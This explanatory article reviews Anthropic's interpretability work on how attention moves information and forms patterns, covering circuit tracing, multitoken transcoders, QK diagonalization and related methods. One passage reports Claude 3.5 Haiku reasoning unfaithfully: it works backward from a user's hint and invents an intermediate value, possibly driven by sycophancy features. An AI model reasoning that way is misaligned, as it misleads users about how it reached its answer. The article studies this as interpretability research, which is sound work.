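# Anthropic's "Progress on Attention" (2025) and the attention gap in circuit tracing

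## What did circuit tracing leave out about attention?

*Progress on Attention* is a short research report that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team put online in April 2025. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, use the internal numbers of a trained neural network to work out which steps lead from its input to its output. A month earlier, the team had published circuit tracing, a method that draws those steps as a graph. The graphs showed what information a model carried from one word to another, but did not show why the model drew on the first word rather than some other. The April report collects the team's attempts to explain this.

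### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron", a simple network of artificial neurons) process each position in the text separately, while attention layers carry information between positions.

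Anthropic's team uses the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the vector at each position as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

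An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head has to settle where to attend, and it has to move something from there. For the first job it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream $x_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields the attention pattern: positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. For the second job the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results according to the pattern, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$:

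$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

An attention head's query and key matrices make up its QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices make up its OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves.

The output is the easier half to analyze because it is linear once the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, so doubling the input doubles the output. The weights themselves are not linear in the input. If a head scores three positions at 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first position about 79% of the attention. If the second score rises to 2, the first position's share falls to about 47%, even though its own score is still 2.

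Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment that gets around this. A researcher runs the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern the first time. On the second run, the recorded patterns replace the ones the heads would compute. In the small attention-only models they studied, this makes the second run a linear function of the input tokens, so the researcher can study the OV circuits first and leave the QK circuits for later.

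### Building an attribution graph

MLP layers are hard to interpret for a different reason. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to rebuild the activations from a few active components. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using a few active features, so it can replace the layer.

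Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to rebuild the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes the squared reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity. The team trained CLTs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had ten million features, with an average of about 88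 active per token (the L0) and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a CLT with thirty million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

When this CLT simply took over from the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the top predicted token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts. (The set was a hard one, since it left out every token that the model had predicted wrongly or with high confidence.) Half is not good enough for explaining one particular answer. So for each prompt under study Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model, in three steps:

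1. They substitute the CLT for the MLP layers.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, copy over its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalization steps (which rescale the stream before a layer reads it), and hold both constant.
3. Wherever the CLT's output misses the true MLP output, they add the difference back as an error term.

The result exactly matches the original model's activations and output on that one prompt. It may still produce them through different mechanisms, so the team then tests its graphs with interventions.

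An attribution graph represents this local model. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the candidate next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten). An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. These routes are fixed, so doubling $a_s$ doubles the edge's weight. The weights of the edges into $t$ add up to the full input that $t$ receives before its threshold, so a researcher can calculate how much of that input each source contributes. An algorithm then prunes the graph, by default to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behavior explained by 20%.

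Giving each edge a fixed weight requires freezing the attention patterns. If attention could vary, strengthening a source feature would send more signal through each head and also change how much each head passes along, both from that feature and from other features. Its effect would then depend on the activations of all the other features, which a fixed edge weight could not express.

### What the frozen patterns hide

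*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025), a follow-up, describes two things that attribution graphs leave out. A graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. It also doesn't show which heads carried a given edge, because the edge combines every head, and every chain of heads, that links the two features.

Sometimes the loss is mild. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters in the right places. "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, an effect the graph has no edge for. Their intervention experiments cannot test this, because even in the underlying model, they hold attention patterns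 at their recorded values while suppressing features. A successful intervention therefore supports the graph's account of what moved, but does not address where the heads attended.

Circuit tracing does much worse on two other prompts in the same paper. One reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output "Sally", but it doesn't explain how the model picked out that earlier token. The missing step is induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already identified heads that do this in two-layer models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own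 graph might count as a regression.

With induction, a reader can at least guess the missing mechanism. The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces that answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", and to the token "B" itself. The graph contains nothing about the war or 1945, because Haiku picked out the right date entirely by selecting where to attend.

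By hand, the team got somewhat further. They found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. From this they conjectured that heads at the end of the prompt seek out the "correct answer" features and copy the option's letter from there. But they also allowed for another mechanism, in which the model tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses the tag to attend straight back to the letter. The graph could not decide between the two. (Kamath and colleagues later explained much of both prompts by tracing attention scores back to features.)

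Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They also say they chose the paper's case studies from prompts where attention was not central, so the published successes are a poor guide to how often the method works.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to a range of behaviors in Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is rough because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, and they say the success rate is hard to quantify.

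Attention is only one of several causes of failure in the other three quarters of cases. Lindsey and colleagues list several conditions under which the method fails: prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, long chains of internal reasoning, answers that don't depend on any single token, obscure or garbled wording that fills the graph with error nodes, and questions about why a model did not do something. They also list completions that copy an earlier word, as with Aunt Sally, and attention accounts for that failure. Among the underlying causes, they include "missing attention circuits", which prevent the method from explaining any behavior that depends on fetching information from earlier in the text. The paper does not divide the failures among these causes, so attention's share of them is unknown.

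One of the paper's success stories, a case of unfaithful reasoning, has the same gap. A user supplies a hint at the answer, and Haiku works backward from it, inventing an intermediate value that leads to the hinted answer. The graph shows this backward reasoning quite well, but not why the model attends to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) may be involved, but they could not trace the link, which is arguably the most useful part for anyone auditing a model's honesty.

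*DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], has the same restriction. It treats attention patterns as constants and leaves their causes to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

### Six questions about attention

An attention score is a product of a query-side term and a key-side term, so one can in principle credit it to pairs of features, one from each position. Ameisen and colleagues saw two obstacles to this. First, the number of pairs grows quickly. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score already splits into ten thousand terms. Second, if models spread one attentional job across several heads (attention superposition), single heads may be the wrong unit to study.

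*Progress on Attention* takes up the problem from here. Adam Jermyn is the first of its twelve authors, and Jack Lindsey, the second, also edited it. All but Rodrigo Luger and Jeff Wu had also co-written *Circuit Tracing*. The authors ask readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Readers have good reason to do so, because much of the evidence consists of the authors' impressions from looking through examples.

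Jermyn and colleagues break the problem into six questions, which in plain words are these:

1. How much superposition is there across the attention heads within a layer?
2. Do the QK side (where information moves from and to) and the OV side (what information moves) naturally belong together, so that one could combine them into single attention features?
3. How many dimensions does an attention feature use in the OV circuit? The measure is the rank of the weight matrix, the number of independent directions it uses. A feature of rank 1 can move only one kind of information, while copying an arbitrary word takes many directions.
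4. How many dimensions does it use in the QK circuit?
5. To what extent are attention features spread across layers?
6. How do attention patterns form, and what is the best way to understand the nonlinear action of the QK circuit?

The attribution graphs leave out the last of these. Jermyn and colleagues call this the core remaining problem and illustrate it with multiple-choice questions, where the model has to choose which answer to attend to, and all of the interesting logic is in that choice.

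## What did the post learn about how attention moves information?

Four of the six questions concern how attention heads divide the work of moving information. Jermyn and colleagues could study these four while taking the model's attention patterns as given. They suspected from the start that models with more attentional jobs than heads put the jobs in superposition. They call each such job an attentional feature.

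### Five features in two heads

In January 2024, Jermyn and two colleagues tried the idea on a toy model, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin of short research notes. They made up five attentional features. Each has a fixed random OV matrix $W_i$ and, in every training sample, a random attention pattern $A_i$. Both are mostly zeros. The target is the output that five heads with these patterns and matrices would produce, with negative values set to zero (a ReLU). The model has to match this target with only two heads. It learns a single mixing matrix, which combines the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

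Let $m_i$ be the pair of numbers that gives feature $i$'s share in the two heads, and let $X$ be the residual stream with one row per position. Before the ReLU, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j$$

The useful terms are those with $i = j$. In every other term, one feature's pattern moves another feature's information. This interference would vanish only if all five pairs $m_i$ were at right angles to each other, but at most two can be in a plane. The trained model therefore had some interference, and "Progress on Attention" describes its geometry as strongly reminiscent of the way simple networks pack many features into few neurons. Sparsity limits the harm from interference because most entries in the unwanted terms are zero. The post reports that superposition tended not to appear with dense OV matrices.

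The toy model starts from ready-made attentional features and patterns, so it can show what training does with such features, but not whether language models have any.

### The multitoken transcoder

The multitoken transcoder (MTC) applies the same kind of mixing to a real model. It is a sparse stand-in for one attention layer. An encoder like that of an SAE reads the residual stream at each source position and computes how active each feature is there. Each feature also has a head loading vector, with one learned number per head, which defines a weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. This mix carries the feature's activation from the source positions to the destination, where a decoder turns it into a vector. Jermyn and colleagues describe the design in words. In symbols, it amounts to

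$$f_i(j) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x_j + b_i), \qquad P^{(i)} = \sum_h \lambda_{ih} A^{(h)}, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{j \le t} P^{(i)}_{tj}\, f_i(j)$$

where $e_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder direction, bias and decoder direction of feature $i$, $A^{(h)}$ is the pattern of head $h$ in the original model, $\lambda_{ih}$ is the head loading, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction at destination $t$.

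In an invented example with one feature, two heads and three tokens, the feature's activations on the tokens are 2, 0 and 0.5. From the third token, head A attends to the three positions with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and head B with weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the feature's loadings are 0.8 on head A and 0.4 on head B, its own attention pattern is 0.76, 0.20 and 0.24. The activation that arrives at the third token is then 0.76 × 2 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 1.64, and the MTC adds 1.64 times the decoder vector to its prediction. The feature's weights can add up to 1.2 because softmax requires only the original heads' weights to sum to 1.

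The MTC can be trained to reconstruct either the attention layer's output alone or the whole residual stream after the layer. To reconstruct the residual stream, the team adds an artificial "head" that always attends to the current token, so that a feature can also stay at the same token and imitate an MLP. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the encoder's activations. Another penalty, on negative values before the ReLU, prevents features from becoming permanently inactive.

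Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, one layer at a time. They could interpret many of the resulting attention patterns. One feature attends to whatever breaks a regularity, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another follows negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its output is positive before the reversal and negative after it. Induction features load mainly on heads the team already knew to be induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly the same loadings.

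They also kept finding features that attend to the current token and, with a negative weight, to the previous one. Such a feature measures how much something has changed between neighboring tokens. The authors don't know what it is for, but suggest it may be the counterpart of an edge detector in image processing.

### One head or several, one layer or several

To test for superposition within a layer, the team trained a second kind of MTC in which each feature keeps only its largest head loading, so a single head carries it. At equal reconstruction error, these single-head MTCs usually needed two to four times more active features (L0) than the first kind. Their features also looked worse to the team and linked unrelated tokens much more often.

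Jermyn and colleagues say this result moderately increased their belief in attention superposition. A single-head MTC was bound to perform somewhat worse than an ordinary MTC, because it is the same model with less freedom. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence, although we can't tell from it what the extra heads contribute.

To study superposition across layers, the team used a different tool, the attention value SAE. A head's value vector at a position is the information it would move from there if it attended to it. The team joined the value vectors of all heads in layer 4 into one vector and trained an SAE on it, did the same for layer 10, and then trained a third SAE on both layers together. These layers were chosen because they contained the clearest induction heads. The joint SAE reached the same error with about half the L0 of the two separate SAEs combined,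 or an error about 0.3 lower at the same L0. The team regards this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

The way "Progress on Attention" combines the separate SAEs' errors may overstate the joint SAE's advantage. The post reports adding the two normalized errors and dividing by the square root of two. Read literally, this turns two errors of 0.20 into 0.28, whereas a joint SAE that did equally well on both layers would score 0.20. This rule alone would produce a gap of 0.3 only if the separate SAEs missed more than 70% of the signal, so it probably doesn't account for the whole advantage.

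A more serious problem is that this experiment doesn't involve attention patterns. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream, and the stream at layer 10 still includes everything written by layer 4. A concept that persists in the stream can therefore appear in the value vectors of both layers. Separate SAEs then use two features for it where a joint SAE uses one, even if the heads in the two layers do unrelated things with it. The result shows that both layers have much of the same information available to move, but not that they share an attentional feature.

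### Do "where" and "what" belong together?

If the positions a head attends to (the QK side) were independent of the information it moves (the OV side), a researcher could find features with an ordinary SAE and then work out which heads move them. If the two are coupled, a method that learns them together should find better features. The MTC learns them together, at least insofar as it chooses among mixes of existing patterns, so Jermyn and colleagues compared its features with those of an SAE in two ways.

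In one comparison, the authors moved each SAE feature through whichever single head moved it most in each context, then compared the results with MTC features on the same texts. The MTC features seemed somewhat cleaner, "but not hugely so", which the authors count as weak evidence for coupling. The comparison relied on visual impressions and was also uneven. The SAE features could use only one head at a time, which favored the MTC, but they could switch heads between contexts, which the MTC cannot do. The authors had not yet tried moving SAE features through all heads at once.

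In the other comparison, which was quantitative, the team trained an encoder only as part of an SAE and attached a second decoder that did not influence it. This decoder had to predict the attention layer's output by moving the SAE's features through single heads. The hybrid did somewhat better than an ordinary single-head MTC when very few features were active and the error was high, and about as well or substantially worse everywhere else. Its features were much harder to interpret, and many attended to everything or responded to unrelated things.

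This is better evidence, but it has a confound. The MTC trains its encoder to predict what the layer writes, while the SAE trains its encoder to rebuild the activations it reads. An encoder trained for the task should usually do better even if "where" and "what" were independent, for example because it can ignore information that no head in the layer moves. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two sides are "likely coupled" and take this as a reason to prefer methods that learn both together.

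### How many dimensions does a feature move?

A skip-trigram is a pattern in which an earlier token A and the current token B together make C likely to come next. It needs only one output dimension, while induction needs many, so one might expect attentional features to come in two families.

An MTC feature has only one output direction, so a single job with many dimensions would appear as many features that share a pattern and differ in content. To look for such groups, the team applied k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number $k$ of groups, to the head loading vectors. Some clusters made sense. One contained induction features for code, another contained features that track where the current token is in its sentence, and a third probably helps to predict delimiters. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law for values of $k$ across many orders of magnitude, with larger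 clusters steadily rarer and no gap in the sizes. Two separate families would instead have produced many small clusters and a few large ones.

Jermyn and colleagues repeated the analysis with the two-layer value SAE because a job spread over several layers could have obscured the earlier result. They measured each feature's loading on a head by the size of its decoder vector within that head, and again found a power law. They now lean toward a continuum, in which some induction features copy large parts of the residual stream and others copy small parts.

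But cluster size is a rough measure of dimension, because head loadings record only which heads carry a feature. If one head does three unrelated jobs, the features for all three can land in the same cluster and look like one job with many dimensions. The continuum could also partly reflect the tool. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team about a program for inspecting attention heads, points out that methods with one output direction per feature split jobs such as copying into many pieces, when these jobs might be better understood whole.

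### SAEs on attention outputs

A simpler approach leaves the heads as they are and trains an SAE on what the layer writes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, had done this for every layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. They train the SAE just before the final multiplication by $W_O$, where the outputs of the heads still sit side by side in one long vector. The direction $d_i$ of a feature then splits into one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the relative length of the slice estimates that head's share in the feature:

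$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Most of these SAEs had an L0 of about 20 or less, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features. They found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular word, and succession features, which continue a sequence (for example, by promoting "17" after "16").

The features also clarified how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and stops just before naming the person John gives milk to, the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that certain heads pass on positional information about the repeated name (here "John"), but did not know what that information was. Kissane and colleagues found features for whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To check this, they replaced the outputs of two attention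 layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had new names and extra filler text but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

Jermyn and colleagues saw similar features in their own model and added them to attribution graphs. With attention output features as extra nodes, a graph shows the layer and position of each attention step, and a reader can look up what each intermediate feature responds to. The authors found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph, or ones a reader could have guessed from it. This is unsurprising, since the old graphs already showed what left one position and what arrived at another, and a node in between mostly repeats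 one or the other.

Output features carry less information than MTC features because the heads behind an output feature vary from prompt to prompt, while an MTC feature has fixed loadings. Researchers can also inspect an MTC feature at both ends, but an output feature only at the destination. However, they can train output SAEs on single positions instead of whole texts. A cross-layer version reduced the error somewhat and simplified the graphs, which the authors took as some further evidence for cross-layer representations.

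The team used neither tool in its next version of attribution graphs. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported that errors from both MTCs and attention output SAEs accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominate the graph. They trained SAEs on the residual stream instead, which meant losing the linear paths through MLP layers that transcoders provide.

### Is attention superposition real?

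By the end of the post, the team was more confident that superposition exists across both heads and layers. They had been wrong about an example of it before. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), Jermyn and two colleagues described small transformers that had to learn skip-trigrams that shared a first token, such as "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2, so one head can't handle both. When there were more of these trigrams than heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

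In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), the team explained that two heads are enough for a large number of these trigrams, with no error. One head attends to the current token and predicts as if the 0 were present. The other attends to the 0 if there is one and then does nothing. If there is none, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. Together the heads compute an "if", and the team was no longer certain that superposition was the right description. Trained models divide the trigrams between the heads less neatly. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* suggests that heads might also share work because the information a head should copy from one token may depend on other tokens it is not attending to.

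Evidence from real language models remains indirect. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 25% of the units in its replacement for attention layers are spread over several heads, although an appendix puts the share at about half. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attentional features are spread across heads, "but we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn, Luger and Joshua Batson co-wrote both the 2026 paper and the 2025 post.

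The two statements are compatible because they set different standards. The reconstruction experiments show that a sparse description of a layer gets shorter when its features can draw on several heads. To confirm an example, Luger and colleagues want a behavior that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several are examined together. They would also welcome a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Cooperation between heads is not enough, so they exclude several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that jointly work out how much room is left on a line of text, because each is interpretable on its own.

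Ordinary cooperation of this kind could produce much of the 2025 result. If two heads share a job but have slightly different patterns, an ordinary MTC can describe the job with one feature that loads on both. A single-head MTC needs two features, which doubles the L0 even though nothing is hidden in either head. Kissane and colleagues found a somewhat similar pair in GPT-2 Small, two induction heads in layer 5 that differ in how much repetition they require. When they altered one of two repeated tokens before the word to be copied, one head's average attention to that word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's stayed at 0.43. The factor of two to four is therefore good evidence that heads share work, but much weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense.

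The existence of heads that do several things doesn't settle the matter either. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 heads whose features all seemed related, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two things. Without using SAEs, they confirmed that one head in layer 10 both copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses.

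Luger and colleagues point out that an attention head writes in many directions, so it can do several jobs with or without superposition. For example, it can put digits along one direction and web addresses along another, and later layers can read each without using any other head. In an MLP layer, a neuron with several meanings would imply superposition, because it writes along only one direction and other neurons have to resolve which meaning applies. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku with three unrelated jobs but could not determine whether it uses superposition. They suggest trying to replace such a head with three simpler ones that each do one job and together reproduce its output.

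## Why could the post not explain where a model attends?

MTCs and SAEs cannot explain how attention patterns form. Only two methods in "Progress on Attention" addressed this problem. One was a new attention layer trained to imitate the original, and the other was an attempt to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of features.

### A wide layer of simple heads

Jermyn and colleagues began with their most ambitious idea, the attention replacement layer, which could have answered most of the six questions at once. This layer has many more heads than the original. It receives the same inputs, and training minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the original's. A penalty pushes every head toward simplicity, and some variants also push the attention patterns toward sparsity. If this works, each new head is one attentional feature with its own QK circuit that a researcher can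 study.

The difficulty is in defining "simple". Forcing every head down to rank 1 would break induction into fragments, while a looser penalty might let unrelated skip-trigrams share a head. The team's solution was to charge each head

$$\left[\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}<\beta<1$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ is the product of its value and output matrices. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so a matrix with rank 3 and unit singular values has a nuclear norm of 3.

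Suppose the original layer implements two independent skip-trigrams, each with rank-1 circuits and unit singular values. Two separate heads cost $1^\beta + 1^\beta = 2$. A single head that does both jobs has a nuclear norm of 2 in each circuit and costs $(2 \times 2)^\beta = 4^\beta$. This is more than 2 whenever $\beta$ is above 1/2, so the penalty favors splitting them. (Simply adding the two norms would not, because the cost would be 4 either way.)

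Now suppose the layer implements induction, with $N$ directions for matching the earlier context and $M$ directions for the information to be copied. A single head has a cost of $(NM)^\beta$. Any match may require copying any content, so rank-1 heads would have to cover every combination, for a total cost of $NM$. The single head has the lower cost whenever $\beta$ is below 1. With ten directions on each side and $\beta = 0.75$, its cost is about 32, compared with 100 for the rank-1 heads.

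Calculating nuclear norms during training takes a lot of compute. Penalizing the squared entries of the query and key matrices has the same effect as penalizing the nuclear norm of $W_{QK}$, and takes much less. This works because, among all ways to factor $W_{QK}$ into a query matrix and a key matrix, the smallest possible sum of squared entries is exactly twice the nuclear norm.

The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams, and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The authors spent a fair amount of time looking for the reason, and their best guess was that they had not optimized the training well. They found this hard to fix because running large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult, and they had no clear metric for choosing among several loss functions and settings. Researchers can compare SAEs by their error at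 a given L0, but L0 is less informative when heads differ in rank, because a head for one skip-trigram and a head that copies any word both count as one.

Jermyn and colleagues set the approach aside and turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem. They still think someone could probably get it to work, though not easily, and say they may return to it with ideas from their later methods.

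### Pairing query features with key features

The team's other attempt, QK diagonalization, leaves out the OV side. It starts from the query and key vectors that a head in the original model computes. One encoder turns each query vector into query features, and another turns each key vector into the same number of key features. A thousand of each would allow a million pairs, but the method lets each query feature interact only with the key feature that has the same index. That leaves a thousand pairs, which lie on the diagonal in a table of all pairs.

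For a single head, with encoder directions $a_i$ and $c_i$ and biases $b_i$ and $d_i$, the simplest version amounts to

$$u_i(t) = \text{ReLU}(a_i \cdot q_t + b_i), \qquad v_i(j) = \text{ReLU}(c_i \cdot k_j + d_i), \qquad \hat{A}_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\Big(\sum_i u_i(t)\, v_i(j)\Big)$$

Each QK feature $i$ contributes a score for every pair of positions, the product of one number for position $t$ and one for position $j$, so its table of scores has rank 1. The method adds up the tables for all features and applies softmax to get the rebuilt pattern $\hat{A}$. Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{A}$ and the head's real pattern, with penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products to keep the number of active features low.

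Comparing patterns rather than scores matters because much of the variation in scores has no effect. If a head scores three positions at 8, −2 and −6, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. Raising the last score from −6 to −2 changes this by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would count as a large error for a method trained to match scores. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 post on an earlier attempt, calls this "attention-irrelevant variance". It also says that separate dictionaries for queries and keys are not enough, because they identify concepts on both sides but not which keys matter to which queries. The researchers had briefly tried such dictionaries, and in a comment on the same post they report needing about 16,000 hidden units to rebuild the patterns comparably well, about as many as for an SAE on the whole residual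 stream at that layer.

Anthropic's team struggled to find any rank-1 setup with both a normalized error of about 0.25 or less and an L0 well below the head dimension, the number of entries in a query or key vector. The head dimension is a natural bound on L0 because a head's score is already a sum of products, one for each entry, so a reconstruction with as many active features as entries is hardly simpler than the head itself.

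In almost every variation, the team could remove all the features except about a thousand induction features and the error barely changed, however many features there were in total. Adding features to an autoencoder normally reduces its error at a given L0, but here it did not.

The team also trained versions on all heads of a layer together, with learned weights for how much each feature contributes to each head's pattern. The superfluous features, which were usually inactive in the single-head experiments, stayed active in the multi-head ones. They tended to cancel out because half raised attention scores and half lowered them.

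The induction features were typically easy to interpret, and many did more than match identical tokens. Some performed induction on surnames, syllables within words that start with C or K, or words for cardinal or spatial directions. Induction also suits the diagonal design best, because it pairs "the current token is X" on the query side with "the previous token was X" on the key side.

Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the failure came from their architecture, meaning that no reasonable number of rank-1 QK features can reproduce how attention patterns form. They said a problem with their training setup could also explain it.

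The canceling features give some support to the training explanation. They incur sparsity penalties and add nothing to the reconstruction, so a solution without them would score better on the training objective, and training didn't find it. But removing them would make the reconstruction sparser without making it more accurate, so this doesn't explain the high error.

The team's next step was to give each feature a higher rank. The encoders become matrices, each feature has a short vector instead of a single number at every position, and the dot product of two vectors replaces the product of two numbers. The post reports no results for this version, and neither do Kamath and colleagues in July 2025 or Luger and colleagues in May 2026. The team has apparently not published on QK diagonalization since.

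### Lorsa, a replacement layer that trained at scale

In the same month as the post, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University published a wide replacement layer of its own, which it later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. He and colleagues call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Instead of using a penalty to find the right rank for each head, they fix the rank of every OV circuit at 1. Head $h$ reads a single number from each source position, averages these numbers according to its attention pattern, and writes the result along a single direction:

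$$z_t^{h} = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}^{h}\,(w_v^{h} \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_t^{h}\, w_o^{h}$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest values of $z$ contribute. This lets the designers make simple comparisons by holding $K$ fixed and looking at the error.

Lorsa learns its own query and key matrices. He et al. would ideally have made these rank 1 as well, but the reconstruction became much worse when the QK dimension fell below that of the original heads. They therefore kept the full dimension and made groups of heads share a QK circuit. Sharing did not make the layer any larger, because 64 heads sharing one 64-dimensional circuit have as many parameters as 64 heads with a rank-1 circuit each.

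They trained Lorsa on every layer of two open models, the small Pythia-160M and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
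| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Many of the resulting heads have narrow functions. On the prompt "36+62=", three Llama heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three. The conference version of the paper, also by He and colleagues, also reports induction heads that match characters rather than whole tokens. These heads resemble the syllable features from QK diagonalization.

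To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o write an explanation of each Lorsa head and SAE feature from example texts, then use it to predict the head's or feature's behavior on other texts. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. This is good evidence that Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as SAE features. But the test covers only when a head is active and which earlier tokens contribute to its activation, not why the head attends to those tokens. A head could therefore score well even if nobody understands its QK circuit.

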